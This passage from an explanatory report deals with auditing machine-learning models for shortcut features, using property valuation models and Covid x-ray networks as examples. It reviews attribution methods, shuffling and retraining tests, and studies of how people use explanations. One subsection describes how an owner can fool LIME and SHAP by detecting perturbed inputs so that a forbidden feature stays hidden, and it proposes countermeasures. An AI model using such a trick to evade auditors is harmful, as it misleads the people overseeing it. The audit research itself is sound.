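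Kim and colleagues also repeated the analysis for overlapping three-year periods. The importance of floor area fell over time, which they link to smaller households and a growing preference for compact homes. The importance of parking rose, and car ownership grew from 0.92 to 1.15 vehicles per household between 2007 and 2017.

These are reasonable guesses, but the size of a SHAP credit depends on how much the homes differ as well as on what buyers pay. The Size model always adds 2 per square metre. If half the houses have 100 square metres and half have 200, the average credit for area is 100. If half have 140 and half have 160, it falls to 20, though the price of a square metre hasn't changed. So floor area could have lost importance in Gangnam because the flats sold in later years were more alike in size. Parking could have gained importance because a 2012 rule required new complexes to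 provide more spaces than old ones, which made complexes differ more in parking. Comparing the price of an extra square metre or parking space in each period would help separate these explanations.

To illustrate individual valuations, Kim and colleagues chose the flats whose prices the models had predicted most accurately, and found that the influence of each feature agreed with theory. A model that is right for the wrong reason would also predict some prices accurately, so flats that break a usual pattern, such as a new flat in a small complex or an old one with plenty of parking, would have been more informative.

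Kim and colleagues caution that SHAP doesn't fully capture causal relations between features and prices. They suggest that loan officers could use it to see when a valuation rests mainly on the reputation of the building's brand, and then judge whether that is a dependable basis for a loan. This seems sensible. For the GDP column, the loan officer would also want to know what happens to the estimate when the GDP figure changes but the flat and the date of sale stay the same.

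## Changing the inputs and watching the price

The loan officer can answer that question by entering the flat again with a different GDP figure and comparing the two estimates. This is an intervention test, which changes or removes an input and measures how the prediction changes. Pfungst ran one when he put blinders on Clever Hans. An auditor who can only submit house data to a model and see its prices can still change an input or shuffle a column. Other tests require retraining the model or finding unusual houses, so they usually come later.

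### Changing one input of one house

To find out whether an estimate depends on a particular input, the auditor changes that input, keeps the rest fixed and runs the model again. Testing only one house can be misleading. The Both model returns 500 only if a house has 200 square metres and a watermark. Suppose another model, Either, returns 500 if a house has 200 square metres or a watermark, and 300 otherwise. All five models fit every past sale, but their prices respond differently to changes:

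| Model | Large house: area cut to 100 m² | Large house: watermark removed | Small house: area raised to 200 m² | Small house: watermark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −200 | 0 | +200 | 0 |
| Watermark | 0 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| Mixed | −100 | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| Both | −200 | −200 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 0 | 0 | +200 | +200 |

On the large house, Either still returns 500 when the auditor changes only one of the two inputs, because the other is enough for the higher price. Changing both together lowers the price by 200. An auditor who changed them only one at a time could wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. The auditor should therefore try several kinds of house, and change suspicious inputs together as well as separately.

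Photographs are harder to edit than numbers. Painting over a logo leaves a patch that may itself affect the prediction, so the auditor needs a control, such as painting over an equally large patch elsewhere. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used a similar control on neural networks that detect Covid on chest x-rays. X-rays carry laterality markers, letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between the sources of the Covid and non-Covid images.

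DeGrave and colleagues took one picture of a patient with Covid and one of a patient without it, and swapped the markers. The predicted odds of Covid fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with Covid and rose by a factor of about a million for the other. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, none of these swaps lowered the odds as much for the patient with Covid, and only four raised them more for the other. They also moved the shoulders of a patient without Covid to the top corners of the picture, where shoulders tended to be in the Covid pictures. This raised the odds by a factor of about 700. But a few edited pictures don't show how often the networks rely on such cues.

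Wan and Lindenthal (2022), in *Towards Accountability in Machine Learning Applications*, tested models on many street-level photographs of houses. One model predicted whether a house would sell for more or less than expected from its other features, and another classified the building's age. They first asked architects and estate agents which parts of a picture should matter. Then they used LIME to switch off random patches and find the most influential ones, and used object-detection software to label what those patches showed.

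Both models relied on doors and windows, but the valuation model relied more on cars than the age model did. Wan and Lindenthal count this as a success, because estate agents also treat expensive cars as a sign of a wealthy neighbourhood. That is debatable, since the car may belong to a visitor. Still, listing the acceptable inputs before the test makes it harder to excuse the results afterwards.

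### Shuffling one column across all the houses

To measure how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature across many houses, the auditor can shuffle that feature's column and leave the others alone. Each house then gets the value of a randomly chosen house. Permutation importance is the resulting increase in error:

importance of feature j = mean |price − estimate with column j shuffled| − mean |price − estimate|

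In the toy market, shuffling the areas gives half the houses the wrong size. The Size model misprices each of those by 200, so its mean error rises from 0 to 100.

| Model | Rise in mean error: area shuffled | Rise in mean error: watermark shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 | 0 |
| Watermark | 0 | 100 |
| Mixed | 50 | 50 |

Both and Either also score 50 on each feature, so shuffling can't distinguish them from Mixed. But it does show that Either uses the watermark, which the edits to the large house didn't show.

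The scores depend on how the auditor measures error. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that in linear regression, shuffling a feature raises the squared error per house by 2 × b² × the feature's variance on average, where b is the feature's coefficient. The variance of area here is 2,500, so the increase is 20,000 for Size and 5,000 for Mixed. Mixed seems to depend on area a quarter as much as Size does when the auditor uses squared errors, and half as much with absolute errors.

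Shuffling can also make a rare shortcut look harmless. If only 2% of the houses had a watermark, shuffling the watermark column would raise the Watermark model's mean absolute error by about 8, even though adding or removing a watermark would still change a house's predicted price by 200.

### Combinations that can't exist

In the toy market, shuffling produces only houses that could exist. In real data, it can create impossible cases, as the marginal Shapley value does, such as a 2007 sale paired with the GDP of 2016. A large increase in error may then be weak evidence of how the model values real houses. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason and propose three alternatives, including a conditional measure of how much a model relies on a feature.

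Shuffling a feature only among houses that are otherwise alike can keep the cases realistic. But in the toy market, all houses of the same size have the same watermark value, so shuffling the watermark this way changes nothing, and even the Watermark model gets a score of zero.

A few exceptions won't help if the auditor looks only at the error. In the earlier set of 100 test houses, 45 large ones have a watermark and five don't. The Watermark model misprices those five by 200 each, so the mean error across the set is 10. After the auditor shuffles the watermarks among the large houses, five still have none, though they are mostly different houses, and the mean error is still 10. Yet on average nine estimates have moved by 200, so it is worth recording how far the estimates move as well as how much the error grows.

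The auditor can shuffle correlated features, such as floor area and number of bedrooms, as a block. Shuffling GDP and the date of sale this way keeps each pair realistic, but it doesn't show which of the two the Gangnam forest used.

### Dropping a column and retraining

Developers often delete a column, retrain the model and compare the errors. In the toy market, deleting either column alone does not increase the error, because calibration then produces either the Size model or the Watermark model, and both fit every sale. If the developer deletes both columns, the best remaining estimate is 400 for every house, with a mean error of 100.

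If retraining without a feature doesn't reduce accuracy, the feature is replaceable, but the original model may still use it. The Watermark model uses only the watermark, yet retraining without the watermark doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model uses floor area instead. The test result would be the same for the Size, Watermark and Mixed models, since retraining discards the weights that distinguish them.

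In a linear regression, the remaining coefficients absorb whatever part of the missing feature they can predict. In the toy data, B = 0.01A − 1. Substituting this into the Mixed model gives:

200 + A + 100(0.01A − 1) = 100 + 2A

That is the Size model.

In real data, a model can use one feature in place of another even when the two are only moderately correlated. NYC Data Science Academy's *Beware of Feature Importance for Business Decisions* describes a student project on about 2,500 house sales in Ames, Iowa. When the student removed the year of construction and reran the model, the rating for overall quality became much more important, although the correlation between the two was only −0.4.

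Adding a feature can be misleading for the same reason. *An XGBoost Property Valuation Postmortem* (Ashok, 2026) describes a model of house prices in Orlando. Adding distances to restaurants, schools, parks and public transport reduced the error by less than 1%, and Ashok concluded that walkability doesn't raise prices there. That may be true, but ZIP codes and neighbourhood names could already have indicated which districts were walkable.

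However, this test is the right one for a developer who wants to remove a spurious feature. If deleting the watermark doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, the developer doesn't need to keep it for accuracy's sake.

### Covered lungs and silent recordings

Another test is to remove the information that should matter and train a model on what is left. If the model still does well, the data contain a shortcut.

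Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, did this with chest x-rays. Most studies at the time took all their Covid pictures from one collection and their other pictures from elsewhere, so a network could succeed by recognising the collection. Maguolo and Nanni scaled each picture so its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered most of the lungs with a black square of up to 300 by 300 pixels. They trained a network to identify which of four collections each covered picture came from.

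Its AUC for telling any two collections apart ranged from 0.92 to 0.999. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) ran a similar audit on five collections of speech recordings that researchers use to develop medical tests. An earlier study of another collection had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on the full recordings, on the first second, and on the silent parts joined together. They turned the sound into features in three ways and tested the classifiers on speakers who were not in the training data.

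These are F1 scores for one set of features, without noise filtering. An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | First second | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
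| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence frequently did as well as or better than full recordings, but the results vary more between collections than this suggests. TORGO looks the most suspicious, because silence beat speech with all three sets of unfiltered features. But it has only 15 speakers, so a test on 20% of them involves three people. In MDVR-KCL, silence did much worse than speech with all three unfiltered sets, although noise filtering reversed the order for one of them.

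The depression result is also weaker than it looks. About 76% of the participants in that collection were not depressed, so a classifier that never diagnosed depression would score about 0.66 on a test group with the same mix. With one set of features, the classifier using full recordings scored no better. If a classifier learns little from speech, getting the same score from silence isn't much evidence of a shortcut. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its result shows that the recording site can be identified from the audio, but not that anyone's diagnosis depended on it.

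Jouaiti and Ma also tried to remove one of the cues, loudness, which seemed to matter most in TORGO based on Shapley values. Loudness can depend on where someone puts the microphone. After they made the recordings equally loud and retrained the model, its score rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.83 for full recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 for silence, so it was evidently using other features instead.

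These experiments can't show what a model with access to the lungs or the speech would use, because the researchers trained new models on the reduced input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that, in general, success on partial input shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. Jouaiti and Ma likewise acknowledge that their study doesn't show that all the performance comes from such cues.

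To test an existing model, an auditor has to leave it unchanged and cover the lungs only in the test pictures. *Mask of truth* (2024) compares combinations of masks on the training and evaluation pictures, for five chest conditions and the eye disease glaucoma. But when the lungs are covered only at test time, the pictures are unlike any in the model's training data, so a fall in accuracy might come from the strange black shape instead of the missing lungs. If accuracy hardly falls, the evidence of a shortcut is much stronger.

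### Houses that break the pattern

To measure how much error a shortcut would cause in use, the auditor needs cases in which the correlation fails. Suppose ten of 100 test houses break the pattern: five are large without a watermark, and five are small with one. The Watermark model misprices each of the ten by 200, and Mixed misprices each by 100. Their mean absolute errors are 20 and 10, but both have a median error of zero. The auditor may have to look for such houses deliberately, because if they made up 1% of the market, a random sample of 100 would contain only about one.

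If every test house breaks the pattern, the Watermark model's mean error is 200, twice that of a model that prices every house at 400. Doing this much worse than guessing is a strong sign of a shortcut, because a model that had learned nothing would do no worse than guessing.

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen created this kind of reversal in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022), using x-rays from a Spanish image bank called BIMCV and a mixed online collection called COVIDx. They trained four networks on Covid pictures from COVIDx and non-Covid pictures from BIMCV. On new pictures arranged the same way, the networks found 84 to 94% of the Covid cases. When the sources were swapped, they found only 4 to 8%.

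Networks trained on the opposite arrangement fell from 98–100% to 42–80%. Those trained on BIMCV alone detected 59–71% of cases in new BIMCV pictures and 57–72% in COVIDx, so their results started lower but were much steadier.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested their networks on x-rays from different hospitals. They trained one set of networks on Covid x-rays collected from publications and websites, and non-Covid x-rays from a single US hospital. These networks lost half their predictive performance when tested on x-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers expected networks trained on the Valencia x-rays to do better, because the Covid and non-Covid x-rays came from the same region, but these also did much worse when tested on the first dataset.

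A drop like this can have other causes. For example, published x-rays may show unusually clear cases of Covid, so DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test counting only those Valencia patients in whose x-rays a radiologist saw signs of Covid. They also tried simpler models, and the gap remained both times. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent.

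The auditor can sometimes break a correlation by removing cases. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that model performance fell when x-rays with chest drains, tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, were excluded. A drain usually means someone has already made the diagnosis, just as a transfer tax in the data means the house has already sold.

The auditor can also leave a whole source out of the training data and test the model on it. For an AVM, the source could be one agency's listings. With the lungs still covered, Maguolo and Nanni left out each of three collections of non-Covid pictures in turn, and their networks' AUC for detecting Covid fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The lowest scores came from leaving out a collection of children's x-rays, which looked very different from the other non-Covid pictures. The networks labelled nearly everything as Covid.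 A failure on a new source shows that a model doesn't transfer, but finding out why takes further tests.

### Later sales in the training data

An AVM in use estimates prices for dates later than the sales it was trained on. A random split doesn't reproduce this, because it puts some later sales in the training data and some earlier ones in the test data. In Ashok's example, a house sold for $450,000 in month eight and the house next to it sold for $460,000 in month ten. With a random split, the model can use the later sale to estimate the earlier price.

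Ashok's first model had an R² of 0.84 with a random split, meaning it accounted for 84% of the variation in prices. Its R² fell to 0.61 when it was trained on sales from 2023 and 2024 and tested on sales from 2025. Ashok blames the fall on leakage, concluding that the model had memorised neighbouring sales. These are one developer's own figures for one city, and some of the fall may have come from changes in the market. A developer could separate the causes by training the model twice, with and without other sales from 2025, and testing both versions on the same 2025 houses. Whatever the cause, 0.61 is the more useful figure for a lender, who can't train a model on next year's sales.

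A time-based split would also have been a good test of how the Gangnam forest model uses GDP. It wouldn't reveal a model's reliance on watermarks unless the agency had changed how it used them from one period to the next.

### When nothing changes

If removing a watermark doesn't change a house's estimate, the watermark made no difference to that estimate, given the house's other inputs. The auditor needs to test many houses to draw conclusions about the model as a whole. If none of 100 randomly chosen estimates changes, the model could still respond to the watermark in up to about 3% of houses, at the 95% confidence level. Joseph Janizek, DeGrave's co-author, told the Allen School that a system can seem to work well on a handful of x-rays, and its problems can become apparent only over many.

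Ruling out one shortcut doesn't rule out others. Dhont and colleagues suspected the letters and symbols at the edges of x-rays, so they erased everything outside the lungs before training and testing. Networks trained on COVIDx still found 80 to 87% of the Covid cases in new COVIDx pictures, compared with 77 to 87% without the erasing, and still did much worse on BIMCV. Dhont and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to overall differences in the pixels, such as contrast and noise, rather than to text. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports part of this explanation, because it found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx but not in BIMCV or two other medically curated collections.

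But retraining without the letters can't show that the original networks ignored them, just as retraining without the watermark can't show that the Watermark model ignored it. DeGrave's marker swaps show that a network can use the letters when they are present. When Dhont and colleagues removed the letters, the retrained networks may have used contrast instead.

A cue can also be split across inputs so that no single input reveals it. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that classifiers did better than chance when they saw only the second sentence, so the data contained a cue. But if such a classifier does no better than chance, the data may still contain a cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed this by hiding each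 answer in two code words, one in each sentence. Neither word alone identified the answer, but a model that saw both sentences could get every answer right.

The same could happen in property data if every listing had two office codes, each 0 or 1, that matched for large houses and differed for small ones. Neither code alone would help a model predict the price, but a model trained on both could price every house correctly. Shuffling one of the codes would reveal that the model relies on them, because half its estimates would then be wrong.

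A model that does well in a new place may still be relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the x-ray beam in images from either of their data sources. If Covid were more common among men in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, though they didn't measure how much these transferable shortcuts contributed. Similarly, if an estate agency has branches in two towns and puts its logo only on photos of large houses in both, the Watermark model will do just as well in the second town as in the first.

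## Testing whether an explanation can be trusted

An auditor who suspects that a model uses the watermark can test this by editing the watermark. But an unknown shortcut could be a logo, a blurred background or the make of a camera, and nobody can edit every possibility. Auditors therefore hope that attribution will point them to inputs they hadn't suspected. With a real model, however, they have no known answer to check the attribution against. If it gives the logo no credit, they can't tell whether the model ignores the logo or the method missed it.

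To test an explanation method against a known answer, researchers plant a spurious feature in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the method finds it.

### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

Adding a watermark to every expensive house isn't enough, because calibration could still produce the Size model. A model doesn't have to use a feature just because the feature predicts the answer. Early benchmarks had this weakness. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models whose features were supposed to have a known order of importance, and found that some attribution methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, criticize Yang's benchmark for this weakness, along with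 a later one that showed dogs and birds against different backgrounds. They found that a model trained on the dog and bird pictures could do well with the animals alone or the backgrounds alone.

Their own solution was to destroy the other evidence. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability r and swapped it otherwise. With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the birds themselves no longer help to predict them. They then altered every picture that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

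max(r, 1 − r)

which is 50% here. If a model gets more than 95% right, it must be using the alteration, and a good attribution should give nearly all the credit to the altered part of the picture:

share of credit = Σ |sᵢ| over the altered pixels ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the credit for pixel i. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, using watermarks, blur, noise and changes in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks passed 95% accuracy, and the researchers tried five attribution methods on those, including LIME and SHAP. None consistently assigned nearly all the credit to the altered region. SHAP did best, assigning the region an average of 69% of the credit when it covered 40% of the picture. Random assignment would have averaged 40%.

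SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small ones, which limits its value in an audit, since a reviewer can spot a large watermark without help. The methods also often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This matters for the Watermark model, which prices a large house at 300 because its photographs have no logo. An owner who asks why the estimate is so low needs an explanation that identifies the missing logo.

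Tests on text gave similar results. In a set of beer reviews with random labels, Zhou and colleagues changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. A network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, and because the labels were random, it must have been using the articles. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of a sentence, as a measure of each word's importance. But the articles got only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select a few words and then classify using only those did much better, though they sometimes also selected articles that had nothing to do with the label.

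### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Zhou and colleagues knew where they had put the watermark, but an engineer who receives a finished model for reading x-rays may not know that it relies on a hospital's tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would help that engineer.

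Researchers trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from hand x-rays, grade arthritis from knee x-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task, they marked the training pictures of one class with a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the network switched to the marked class. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

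They then tried three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. They used four methods, all based on how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel.
- Concept activation measures how strongly the output for a class responds to an idea that the user supplies through example pictures, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag".
- Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced the network's error on the picture in question.

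For the heatmaps, they used a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 strong. These are the ranges across the four methods for the hand x-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Desired similarity | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on marked pictures, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
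| Spurious against normal network, on unmarked pictures | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious against normal network, on marked pictures | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A user who suspects that the model relies on the tag, and runs an explanation method on a tagged picture, will probably see the tag highlighted. The same user would not find the blur this way, even when looking for it.

Someone who doesn't suspect a problem may look only at ordinary pictures, as in the second comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown signal. The similarity scores alone don't quite prove this, because for three of the four methods they were below 0.4 with the tag, so the spurious network's heatmaps did look different from the normal network's. But a reviewer with only one model has no normal network to compare it with, and even a strange-looking heatmap can't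 highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

The third comparison concerns false alarms. Normal networks ignore the tag, but their heatmaps still tended to highlight it on tagged pictures, so a reviewer relying on them could reject a sound model. In one case, with dog pictures and the simplest of the four methods, the normal network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag, compared with 0.71 for the spurious network's heatmaps.

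Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but did poorly on the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist, they couldn't distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones. Concept activation gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Training-point ranking worked for all three signals if the researchers started from a marked picture, because the list then contained more marked pictures. But a user who doesn't know about the signal has no reason to start from a marked picture. One common score for these lists, the share of pictures that belong to the correct class, was even higher for spurious networks than for normal ones.

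Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings of the spurious models:

| Explanation shown | People not told about possible spurious signals | People told |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
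| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the model. Some of the caution also extended to a normal model. Among people without a warning, seeing the influential training pictures lowered its median rating from 4 to 3.

These results support using attribution to check a suspicion, at least about something visible. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, and the output that the signal would favour. To check whether an AVM relies on the asking price, that means using listed homes, since unlisted homes don't have one.

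All these experiments used pictures, so the results apply most directly to AVMs that read photographs. The user of such a model has to recognise a shortcut in a patch of pixels, whereas a table has a named column for each feature, so a large credit for "watermark" would be hard to overlook. A shortcut in a table can still be as hard to notice as the blur if it is a pattern across many columns, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

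### Bright features attract credit

False alarms would be less worrying if a feature got much more credit when the model relied on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did. The third version had no watermarks.

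The networks trained on the confounded pictures learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced pictures scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then took test pictures with and without the watermark and explained every network's predictions with five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP. They divided the average credit per pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 for pictures with a watermark and about 1 for pictures without, whichever pictures the network had trained on. If the methods had tracked what the networks learned, the ratio should have been high mainly for the confounded networks.

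The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The difference between training on confounded and on balanced pictures accounted for only 2 to 3%. When networks that had never seen a watermark were also included, training accounted for 8 to 31%, largely because the watermark received the most credit in those networks, which couldn't have learned to use it as a shortcut.

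A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. The AUC of networks trained on these fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer went with the class. For four of the five explanation methods, the importance assigned to lightness mostly followed how bright the test picture was, even for networks trained without these changes. The fifth, an older method called deconvolution, showed a clear effect of brightness changes only for the confounded networks.

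The watermark also made pixels brighter, so Clark and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the numbers reversed, using 1 for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about equally well. But under two of the methods, including SHAP, the watermark's area now got less credit when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

A method that compares each input with zero could produce this reversal, as the toy market shows. The Watermark model is 300 + 200B, where B = 1 means there is a logo. If the column instead records C = 1 for no logo, the same model becomes 500 − 200C. For a large house with a logo, comparing with zero credits B with 200 but C with nothing, because C is already zero. The results differ only because the column is coded differently. Comparing with a background sample of real houses avoids this problem.

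Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes of attribution, including the horse pictures with the copyright tag. They tested two versions of the heatmap method from that study, with the same settings, and found that it highlights watermarks whether or not the network relies on them. The heatmaps alone were therefore weak evidence that the horse classifier relied on the tag. That conclusion still stands because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed it by editing the pictures.

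The study tested only one standard type of network, used only each method's default settings, and didn't control how informative the rest of each picture was. A network trained on balanced pictures might also need to recognise the watermark to work out what is underneath. An explanation that credited the watermark would then be correct, but it wouldn't indicate a shortcut. An auditor who sees a highlighted logo therefore still has to find out how the model uses it.

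### Hiding a feature from LIME and SHAP

So far this report has assumed that the model's owner is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how an owner can keep using a forbidden feature while the explanations list harmless ones.

The trick exploits the altered copies of a house that both methods depend on. When the data has many columns, a lot of these copies look odd, such as a studio with eight bedrooms. The model's owner can train a second model to recognise the odd copies. The combined system then prices realistic houses by their watermark and odd ones by their floor area. Customers submit only real houses, so they always get the watermark price. LIME and SHAP mostly measure how the system prices odd houses, so their explanations name floor area.

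Ordinary accuracy tests won't expose the trick, because they also use real houses. An auditor is more likely to expose it by making changes that keep the record realistic, such as submitting a real house's photographs with and without the logo. Researchers are also working on explanation methods that are harder to manipulate, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

An owner may be able to mislead users without a trick, simply by choosing which explanation to give. Jessica Hullman, in a 2023 post on a statistics blog, describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where the owner and the user both want an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where the owner would prefer to conceal something. For example, a lender that refuses a loan has little reason to tell applicants which small change would have got them accepted. Different methods give very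 different explanations of the same prediction, so the lender can pick one that is correct by some definition but leaves out what matters. An owner could do this with the appraisal model by using only the agency's own listings as the background sample, which attributes none of the prediction to the watermark.

Von Luxburg concluded that laws giving people a right to an explanation don't address this problem. That is true of a law that lets the company write the explanation and choose the method. A law could instead let an independent auditor choose the houses and the background sample, and query the model that customers use. The auditor would also need to check that the company hasn't supplied a cleaner model for the audit.

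### What a theorem rules out

Attribution methods can fail even when everyone is honest. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that certain methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the prediction minus the starting point, and linear if each input's credit in a sum of two models is the sum of its credits in each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, one of the heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues and Clark and colleagues tested. LIME isn't complete, so the result doesn't cover it.

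The other assumption is that the model comes from a "moderately rich" class, which roughly means it can bend in many places. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but ordinary hedonic regressions don't.

A model with one feature shows why richness matters. Suppose it prices 100 square metres at 300 and 200 square metres at 500, and the background sample contains equal numbers of each. The average is 400, so any complete method that starts from this average must credit the large house's area with 100. That credit is correct whether the model would price 210 square metres at 520, 500 or 480, so an owner can't learn from it whether a small extension would raise the estimate. If the model were a straight-line formula, the two known prices would be enough to answer this, because the estimate would rise by 2 for every extra square metre.

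The theorem shows only that attribution can fail in this way. It covers several common uses, including describing a model's behaviour near one case, identifying spurious features, and telling people what to change to get a different result.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising, since nobody should expect a simple summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. It offers a bleaker theorem, that attribution fails even on extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes crediting groups of features instead of single ones. In an appraisal, grouping floor area with number of rooms would be sensible. But a group of floor area and the watermark would get 100 in the Size, Watermark and Mixed models alike, hiding the difference an auditor needs to find.

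Bilodeau and colleagues propose answering the question more directly, by stating it precisely and then running the model repeatedly. The owner can submit the house at 210 square metres and see the new estimate. An auditor can rerun the model on a few hundred houses with the logo removed. The theorem doesn't rule out either test, because neither infers the answer from attribution credits. Attribution may still help in choosing which questions to ask.

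### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

Even a completely faithful explanation helps only if people can use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The models were linear regressions fitted to apartment sales on the Upper West Side. Some people were shown a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others one with eight. Within each group, some saw the coefficients and others saw only a black box. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

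In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then valued twelve more. For each of the twelve, those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers included the last two apartments to test whether people would notice the models' mistakes. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models priced both far too high because they added $350,000 for each bathroom without considering the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

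People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Accepting the model's price would have been more accurate on average than adjusting it.

On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's excessive price than people who couldn't. On the one with two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model, but those who saw them estimated the price less accurately. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with a model, whether or not they could see its coefficients, but did worse on ordinary apartments.

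A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's prediction had anchored them to a high figure.

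A fourth experiment with 800 people tested the first idea by warning some of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model, as before. With the warning, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference, and people made larger corrections whether or not they saw them.

Transparency didn't help people catch the mistakes in any of the four experiments, and in three of them it did some harm. The participants were members of the public using one kind of model, and an appraiser might notice a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat without a warning. The model also gave too much weight to a reasonable feature, whereas people would probably be more likely to notice a coefficient of $200,000 for an agency's logo.

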